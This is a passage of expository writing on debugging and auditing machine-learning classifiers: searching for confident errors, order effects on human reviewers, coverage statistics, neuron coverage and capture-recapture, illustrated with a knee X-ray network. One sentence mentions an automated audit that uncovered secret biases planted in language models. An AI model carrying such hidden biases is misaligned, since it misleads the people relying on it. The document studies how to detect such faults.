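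The search has two stages. The software first divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. Then it decides from which group to take the next input. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each find is worth 1, minus a fraction of the cost of labelling the input. After trying every group once, the software picks the group i with the highest value of

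average payout of group i so far + uncertainty bonus for group i

The bonus is large for rarely tried groups, so a group with one unlucky result gets tried again. Each find leaves fewer undiscovered errors in a group, so recent results count more than old ones.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 sentences from film reviews, 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective, 50,000 Amazon reviews and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. For the two sets of sentences, they removed some kinds of example from the training data. For the Amazon reviews, they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The photographs had the colour gap described above. They counted a prediction as confident if its score was above 0.65, a low threshold, and allowed the search to request labels for 20 per cent of the confident predictions.

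To check the first stage, they measured how evenly the errors were spread over the groups, using entropy. If p is the share of all confident errors that fall into a group, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of the errors across groups is 0 if all the errors are in one group and 2 if they are spread evenly over four. It was 32 to 37 per cent lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The errors were therefore clearly concentrated, but far from confined to one or two groups.

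The complete search had lower regret (the gap between its total reward and that of an ideal search) than random selection or picking the least certain of the confident predictions. It also had lower regret than picking the inputs that differed most from the training data, although that approach uses data the others do not. On the photographs, the software kept selecting white chihuahuas and brown dogs but soon selected fewer white cats, which the training data had included.

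In these experiments, the missing kinds of input were common enough to form groups, and the features could describe them. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that without such features no algorithm could do better than a blind search. If the software uses image patches as features, they could probably describe a hospital tag, but not an overall blur. The person also supplies only labels, so if the model calls a tagged knee arthritic and it is, the prediction counts as correct and the search moves on. She would still need an explanation to notice that the model had relied on the tag.

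### Whether the order of errors matters

The order in which the software shows its chosen examples could also influence the person. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people came to mistrust a system if they saw its mistakes first, and relied on it too much if they saw its successes first. But those participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the system. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in a task closer to explanatory interactive learning.

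Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, 60 per cent of which had a correct box. The share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed constant for the rest.

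The order made little difference. Participants' boxes covered about 76 per cent of the correct area on average in every group. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the classifier had misplaced its box. People who had seen many errors early were slightly less inclined to follow the classifier on these images, and their boxes overlapped its box by an average of 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. All three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

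In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the classifier in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and the second session was the same for everyone. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the classifier in the second, and only a tiny effect on the quality of their corrections. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to explanatory interactive learning.

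That conclusion is well supported for simple tasks like this one, but it does not extend to narrative bias. In the first experiment, every group saw the same errors at different times. Narrative bias arises when the errors never appear, so shuffling the examples would not correct it. Finding a face also takes no expertise, unlike judging a knee X-ray. Even on this task, the participants' boxes covered 88 per cent of the correct area on easy images but only 62 per cent on difficult ones. A method that picks inputs the model is uncertain about may well pick ones that are difficult for people too, so the assumption of perfect corrections in Teso and Kersting's simulations is optimistic.

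### What each kind of selection costs

The person has the least work to do when the software selects uncertain inputs, because they judge one example at a time and don't have to search. This is often a good way to train an accurate model with few labels. It is a much weaker way to check a model, because the examples that improve the model fastest don't necessarily represent its faults. Searching the confident predictions takes no more effort per example, but the labels may improve the model little if most of those predictions are correct.

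Human-led selection takes more time and knowledge than reading local explanations. A supervisor has to understand a set of rules, decide which one is suspicious and find or invent a counterexample. The rules also change whenever the model is retrained. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that their method is more demanding, but argue that it is worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. This is the case in hospitals, but doctors have little time, and nobody has measured how long they would take to check 30 rules or how many mistakes they would find.

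Popordanoska and colleagues therefore suggest mixing the two, though they did not test this. The software would normally choose the examples, and the supervisor would take over at regular intervals, whenever she asks to see the rules, or when further labels barely change the model. Regular intervals seem safest, since a supervisor who has seen only examples that make the model look good has no reason to ask for the rules. Labels that barely change the model can mean either that the software keeps choosing examples from a few known clusters or that the model has little left to learn.

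## Measuring how much a debugging session has covered

Whether the software or a supervisor chooses the examples, the hospital will want to know how much of the network the engineer has examined by the end of a debugging session. The number of explanations she has read doesn't answer this, because coverage is a share of some total. She has to say what that total is, which could be the inputs, the subgroups or the kinds of bug.

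### Inputs, subgroups and kinds of bug

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 test X-rays. The engineer divides them into 12 subgroups by clinic (three), sex (two) and age band (two). She also lists eight kinds of bug. Five are reliance on tags, image borders, blur, brightness and contrast. The other three are wrong labels, a label that measures the wrong thing, and unequal error rates. The table shows what three sessions would cover.

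| Session | Inputs | Subgroups | Kinds of bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags every heat map that falls mostly outside the joint | 100% | 12 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| The engineer reads five heat maps from each subgroup | 0.6% | 12 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| She alters tags, borders, blur, brightness and contrast in 400 X-rays of older men from one clinic | 4% | 1 of 12 | 5 of 8 |

The first session covers every input but would miss a network that relies on the blur of the joint. The last would probably catch that, but it doesn't cover women or the other two clinics. She could also say she had covered a subgroup after looking at five X-rays from it, but that is far too few to measure its error rate, because small groups have wide confidence intervals.

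Only the inputs have an obvious total, and it counts only those in the test set. The number of subgroups depends on how finely she divides the patients. Dividing them further by two types of scanner and two weight bands would turn 12 subgroups into 48. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of bug, so "5 of 8" mainly measures how much of her own list she has covered.

### The chance of missing a fault

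For a fault that shows up in explanations, she can calculate how likely she is to miss it. Let p be the share of inputs whose explanation shows the fault, for example the share of X-rays with a tag. Let q be the chance that she recognises the fault when she reads such an explanation. A randomly chosen X-ray then reveals the fault to her with probability pq and fails to do so with probability 1 − pq. If the inspections are independent, she misses the fault in all n of them with probability

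(1 − pq)ⁿ

The table shows this probability for a tag on 1 per cent of X-rays.

| Random inspections | Chance of missing the tag, q = 1 | Chance of missing the tag, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% |
| 299 | 5% | 41% |
| 998 | below 0.01% | 5% |

So she needs 299 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding the tag if she always recognises it, and 998 if she recognises it three times in ten. If she never recognises the fault (q = 0), she will miss it however many explanations she reads. She is roughly in this position if the network relies on an overall blur, because a heat map cannot show whether the network is using the blur or some other property of the same pixels.

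The "movie" bug that Idahl and colleagues planted in film reviews appeared in fewer than 3.3 per cent of inputs, so someone who reads ten random explanations has at least a 71 per cent chance of not seeing it. In an experiment that shows participants only inputs with the bug, every input has it.

The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it treats each recognition as independent. Someone who misses the significance of one tag will probably miss it in the next. Suppose that 30 per cent of engineers know that hospitals tag their X-rays and always recognise the fault, while the other 70 per cent never do. The average q is still 0.3, but after 998 inspections the chance of missing the fault is about 70 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Adding a second reader with a different background would reduce that chance more than having the same engineer inspect another thousand X-rays.

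It also describes one fault at a time. If a network has 20 independent faults and she has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, she should expect to miss one.

### What a clean sample shows

An engineer who has found nothing can use the formula in reverse. Assume for now that she would always recognise the fault. She looks for the largest p at which a clean sample of n X-rays would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

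(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean X-rays, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. If the fault were more common than that, she would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

Three per cent of 10,000 X-rays is still 300 patients. If she recognises the fault only three times in ten, the limit becomes 3/(nq), or 10 per cent. It is weaker again for a subgroup. If only eight of the 100 X-rays came from the smallest clinic, the fault could affect 31 per cent of that clinic's X-rays even if she never fails to recognise it. (The rule of three is too rough for so few cases and would give 38 per cent.)

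These calculations need a random sample. If the software picks the X-rays about which the network is least certain, a tagged X-ray no longer has the same chance of being picked as any other. Suppose tags are on 1 per cent of the X-rays in the pool, and the software is 20 times less likely to pick a tagged X-ray than an untagged one. Only about 0.05 per cent of the X-rays she sees will then have tags, and she will have an 86 per cent chance of missing the fault after 299 inspections. Selecting X-rays this way also produces narrative bias when it hides confident errors.

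Selecting X-rays can also help her find a fault, as when she sorts them by how much of the heat map falls outside the joint. But if she finds no fault in the X-rays at the top of the list, she still can't calculate an upper limit, because she doesn't know how often the sorting would have put X-rays with the fault there. Weighting each X-ray by its chance of selection would correct for this only if every X-ray had some known chance, and a rule that always picks the X-ray the model is least certain about gives most X-rays no chance. The simplest remedy is to spend part of the session on a random sample and calculate the limit from that sample alone.

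### How far an explanation reaches

A random sample is one way to extrapolate from the explanations she has read. The other is to rely on what each explanation claims about similar inputs. A local explanation (R, g) offers the simple classifier g as a stand-in for the model inside the region R, which holds a share Λ (the local mass) of all inputs. The regions of n explanations may overlap, so the chance that a random input x′ falls in any of them is at most the sum of their local masses:

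P(x′ ∈ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) ≤ Λ₁ + … + Λₙ

If a bank explains ten decisions with Anchors rules that each apply to 4 per cent of applicants, the rules together cover at most 40 per cent of applicants, and less if some applicants satisfy several rules. If each heat map has a local mass of one in a billion, 100 of them cover at most one X-ray in ten million.

The engineer can still apply the rule of three to such heat maps, because the rule depends on choosing the X-rays at random and works even if each explanation applies only to its own X-ray. After 300 clean maps, she can say that a visible cue is probably rare, but she can't use any of the maps to predict what the network relies on in the next X-ray.

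Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use local mass to study how much data someone needs to check whether explanations are true. They imagine a company that screens job applications and could adjust its explanations to look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, sees a random sample of applications with their decisions and explanations but cannot query the model. The auditor wants to estimate the share of applications whose explanation has a local loss above a threshold γ, meaning the explanation disagrees with the model too often inside its own region.

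To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applications from the same region. Among n random applications, about nΛ fall inside it. If the local mass Λ is one in a thousand, 1,000 random applications include about one test case.

Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, and ε the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor accepts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of box-shaped explanations that defeat it. With at most

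c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

applications, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, the estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. As ε shrinks, the exponent of λ approaches 1, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. They also describe an auditing method that needs no more than about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) applications, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two margins. It explains one half of the data and uses the other half to test those explanations. Since this also grows as 1/λ, local mass really is what determines the difficulty.

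To show how small λ can get, they construct a simple dataset in d dimensions. The data lie on three spheres, one inside the other, with almost the same radius. Points on the middle sphere belong to one class, and points on the inner and outer spheres belong to the other. An explanation method now has to describe the model around a point on the outer sphere, using a ball for R and a linear classifier for g. If the ball is large, it contains curved pieces of all three spheres, which no flat boundary can separate. If it is small enough for a flat boundary to work, it contains almost no data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most

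3^(1 − d)

This is one in nine for d = 3 but about one in 1.2 billion for d = 20, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels.

This dataset is artificial, and real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect heat maps of photographs to have a tiny local mass too, because the linear model behind one map would hardly work on any other natural image. This is plausible, but they have not measured it. For tables with few columns, they think Anchors can give explanations that an auditor could check.

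Their results are about checking explanations, not finding bugs. A single truthful heat map can expose the tag however small its local mass, and explanations can pass the audit and still mislead people in other ways. The results don't cover SHAP, which does not define a region, and they assume the auditor cannot query the model. But the engineer has the network, so she can create as many altered X-rays inside a region as she likes.

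### Explanations that save queries

Explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit if the auditor can choose the inputs and trust the answers. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study this case in *XAudit*. Their auditor checks whether a hidden model depends on a particular feature, such as whether a lender's model uses the postcode. She submits any applications she chooses and receives a decision and a truthful explanation for each.

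Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode until a pair gets different decisions. By the miss formula, if a share ε of all such pairs would get different decisions, she needs about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs to limit the chance of finding none to δ. For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, she needs about 300 pairs.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation can replace all of these pairs. It gives the closest application that would have received the other decision. The shortest path to a flat boundary is at a right angle to it, so the differences between the two applications are proportional to the model's weights. If the postcode is the same in both, its weight is zero, so the model does not use it.

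Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case, a truthful rule gives the auditor no information beyond what she could infer from the decision alone. With more typical rules, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to reach a lower error on the Adult income data.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the path includes the feature. If it doesn't, she changes another value on the path to enter a different branch. On a tree with 188 nodes, trained on the Adult data to a depth of nine, this took 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. On a much larger tree for credit defaults, it took 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

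These savings depend on knowing the model's type, and the guarantees for linear classifiers and trees do not apply to the hospital's ResNet. They also depend on the model's owner giving honest explanations, because an auditor who has to check the explanations first may lose the advantage. Estimating the precision of an Anchors rule to within 1 percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while random testing can detect an effect in 1 per cent of pairs with a few hundred. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations if the owner may be lying. Even with honest explanations, the auditor must already have a feature in mind, so the method efficiently checks one item on her list of possible bugs but does not add to the list.

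### Recall on planted bugs

The engineer can measure how good she is at finding faults by having a colleague plant some. Her recall is

planted bugs found / planted bugs

By this measure, the automated search for unstated biases in language models found 34 of 40 secret biases, a recall of 85 per cent. Measuring a person's recall would take a similar number of trials, because finding 14 of 20 planted bugs is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent.

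Anyone measuring recall should report it separately for each kind of bug, because the total can hide differences between them. Someone who finds all ten planted tags and none of ten planted blurs has an overall recall of 50 per cent, but her recall is 100 per cent for tags and zero for blurs. Results for one kind of bug also don't carry over to another, as the experiments with planted cues showed for tags and blur.

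The colleague should check that the network has learned each planted cue. Idahl and colleagues suggest comparing it with a network trained on the original data. A network that has learned the cue should do clearly worse than that one on unaltered examples. They describe a planted cue by how many inputs contain it and by the largest share of those inputs that have the same label. A cue needs to be common and predictive enough for the model to learn it, but natural enough that people can't spot it in the raw data.

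Planted bugs also give an estimate of q, the missing number in the miss formula. Suppose she looks at 40 heat maps of tagged X-rays from a network that relies on the tag, mixed with ordinary ones, and objects to 12 of the 40. Her q for tags is then about 0.3. This is probably an overestimate for the real session, because she knows she is being tested.

### Counting what the discovered errors represent

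Another measure of a session is how much of the data the discovered errors represent. Lakkaraju and colleagues' search for unknown unknowns gives each confident error the same value. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that a search can then earn a high score by finding the same error repeatedly. On photographs of cats and dogs, the best strategy under that scoring kept returning similar-looking tabby cats near a cage.

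In their model, a discovered error also "covers" similar inputs, because it tells people something about how the classifier behaves there. If c(x) is the classifier's confidence on input x and S is the set of discovered errors, the value of a search is

U = Σₓ c(x) × max over s in S of sim(x, s)

The similarity sim falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs get further apart. Suppose three inputs each have a confidence of 0.9. The first is a discovered error, with a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0 to the third. The value is 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 0) = 1.62. Discovering that the second input is also an error would add only 0.18, while discovering that the third is an error would add 0.9.

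At each step, Bansal and Weld's search picks the input with the highest expected gain. On recreated versions of the four datasets used by Lakkaraju and colleagues, its total gain was 24 to 46 per cent higher than that of the earlier search, which was designed for a different goal. It achieved 48 to 74 per cent of the gain of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors.

Bansal and Weld also report that their search did better than picking the least certain inputs. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found the opposite. They ran both searches on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four datasets, with 100 queries per search, and picking the least certain inputs gave the higher value on all four. Their samples were smaller than Bansal and Weld's test sets and they allowed more queries, which may explain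 part of the disagreement.

Maurer and Bennette identify a real flaw in the formula. It multiplies similarity by the classifier's confidence on the inputs near an error, not its confidence on the error itself. A search can therefore score well by finding many low-confidence errors near confident predictions. They add that some confident errors are normal. A classifier that is 65 per cent certain, the usual threshold for a "confident" prediction, should be wrong 35 per cent of the time. Their own formula adds ln(1/(1 − c)) for each discovered error, where c is the classifier's confidence, and subtracts the average distance from an input to the nearest discovered error. The reward for an error is 1.0 at a confidence of 0.65 and 3.0 at 0.95.

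Neither formula measures well how much the engineer has examined. Bansal and Weld's formula gives no credit for correct predictions, so a thorough search of a sound network scores zero, the same as a careless search of a bad one. They acknowledge that correct predictions can help show where a blind spot ends. The score also depends on the measure of similarity. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their pixels, and by that measure two X-rays of different knees may be very different even if both carry the same tag.

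### Neuron coverage

Software engineers measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by the share of its code that the tests have run. Neuron coverage, which researchers introduced in 2017 with a testing system called DeepXplore, applies the same idea to neural networks. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces the number of neurons counted as active from four to one, and the coverage from 67 to 17 per cent.

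At low thresholds, the measure is too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100 per cent coverage, so an engineer who stopped there would have examined very little.

Tests with higher coverage don't reliably find more errors either. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. They used adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error, and extended them to activate more neurons. The attacks caused clearly more errors as neuron coverage rose in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the relationship was negative in 33. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of testing, though they don't call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors behind earlier, more positive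 results probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage.

Later measures replaced the threshold with statistics of the neurons' outputs. The best known of these, NLC, adds up the variances and covariances of the outputs in each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues criticise it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that people can tell when to stop.

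NLC has none of these properties. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. After two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5, it falls to 62.5, although the engineer has tested more. If the value is updated only when it rises, as NLC's developers proposed, the result depends on the order of the tests, and is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42 per cent.

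*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests seven such measures on five transformer language models across four tasks. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly responded to novelty. They tracked variety better. Coverage rose as expected with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (the paper gives the gain as both 4.56 and 3.35 per cent).

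Neuron coverage could therefore show the engineer that her test X-rays are all alike, but it does not measure what she has examined. If one neuron responds to the tag, a single tagged X-ray in the test set will activate it and count as coverage, even if nobody notices that the neuron determines the diagnosis.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two people's findings to estimate how many bugs remain. Biologists developed it to count animals, and software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

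Suppose two people debug the same model separately. One finds 12 bugs, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second person found 4 of the first person's 12, or a third. If she also found about a third of all bugs, and she found 10, there must be about 30. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the general formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

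where n₁ and n₂ are the two people's totals and m is the overlap. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different bugs, so about 12 remain. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With 3 shared bugs it would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that one person finding a bug doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Both assumptions usually fail in a way that makes the estimate too low. If the model also relies on 30 properties that no heat map can show, and both people read only heat maps, their lists stay the same and the estimate is still 30, although the true number is 60.

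This can happen even when every bug can be found. If two people each have a 0.9 probability of finding each of 20 obvious bugs and a 0.1 probability of finding each of 40 subtle ones, each person will find 22 bugs on average. They will share about 16.6, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29 bugs, less than half of the real 60. The overlap is large because both people find the same bugs easy to spot, and it makes the search look almost complete.

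Experience with ordinary software supports this concern. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger noted that few studies had tested the method with only two inspectors.

Two people who use different methods, such as reading heat maps and altering X-rays, would share fewer blind spots. But if each method finds bugs that the other cannot, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. The estimate is most useful as a warning that many bugs may remain, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop looking.

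### A coverage statement for the knee network

Suppose the engineer has spent two weeks on the network. She read the heat maps of 300 X-rays drawn at random from the 10,000 that the hospital's three clinics took last year. She also read another 100 that the software chose because the network was uncertain about them. To measure her own attention, she looked at 40 maps with a planted tag and recognised the tag in 28, so her q for tags is about 0.7. She also ran counterfactual tests for the tag, blur and brightness, using 400 X-rays for each. A colleague read the same 300 maps separately.

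For the random sample, the upper limit is 3/(300 × 0.7), or about 1.4 per cent. Her true q could be as low as 54 per cent, which would raise the limit to about 1.8 per cent. The 100 uncertain X-rays don't count towards this limit. The smallest of the 12 subgroups had only nine X-rays in the sample, so its limit is about 40 per cent. She noted four suspicious cues and her colleague noted three, two of which were the same. This overlap suggests there are about six cues in all, one more than the five they found. The true number is probably higher, because both of them read heat maps.

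Her statement to the hospital could look like this:

| | What the engineer examined | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 300 of 10,000 X-rays, at random | If another cue as visible as the tag affected more than about 1.8% of X-rays, she would probably have noticed it | Rarer cues, up to about 180 X-rays a year; cues that heat maps do not show |
| Subgroups | All 12 combinations of clinic, sex and age band | No visible difference in what the network relies on | Error rates in every subgroup; cues in the smallest one; patients with metal implants, whom the hospital does not record |
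| Kinds of bug | Tag, blur and brightness, each on 400 X-rays | Adding the tag changed 53% of "healthy" answers to "arthritis" (margin of error 5 points); blur and brightness each changed fewer than 2% | Tags in other positions, combinations of changes, image borders, contrast, wrong or badly chosen labels; probably at least one more suspicious cue |

The statement applies to this version of the network and to X-rays like last year's. The hospital will have to retrain the network to remove its reliance on the tag, and the engineer will then need a new random sample and new tests, because the retrained network may rely on something else.
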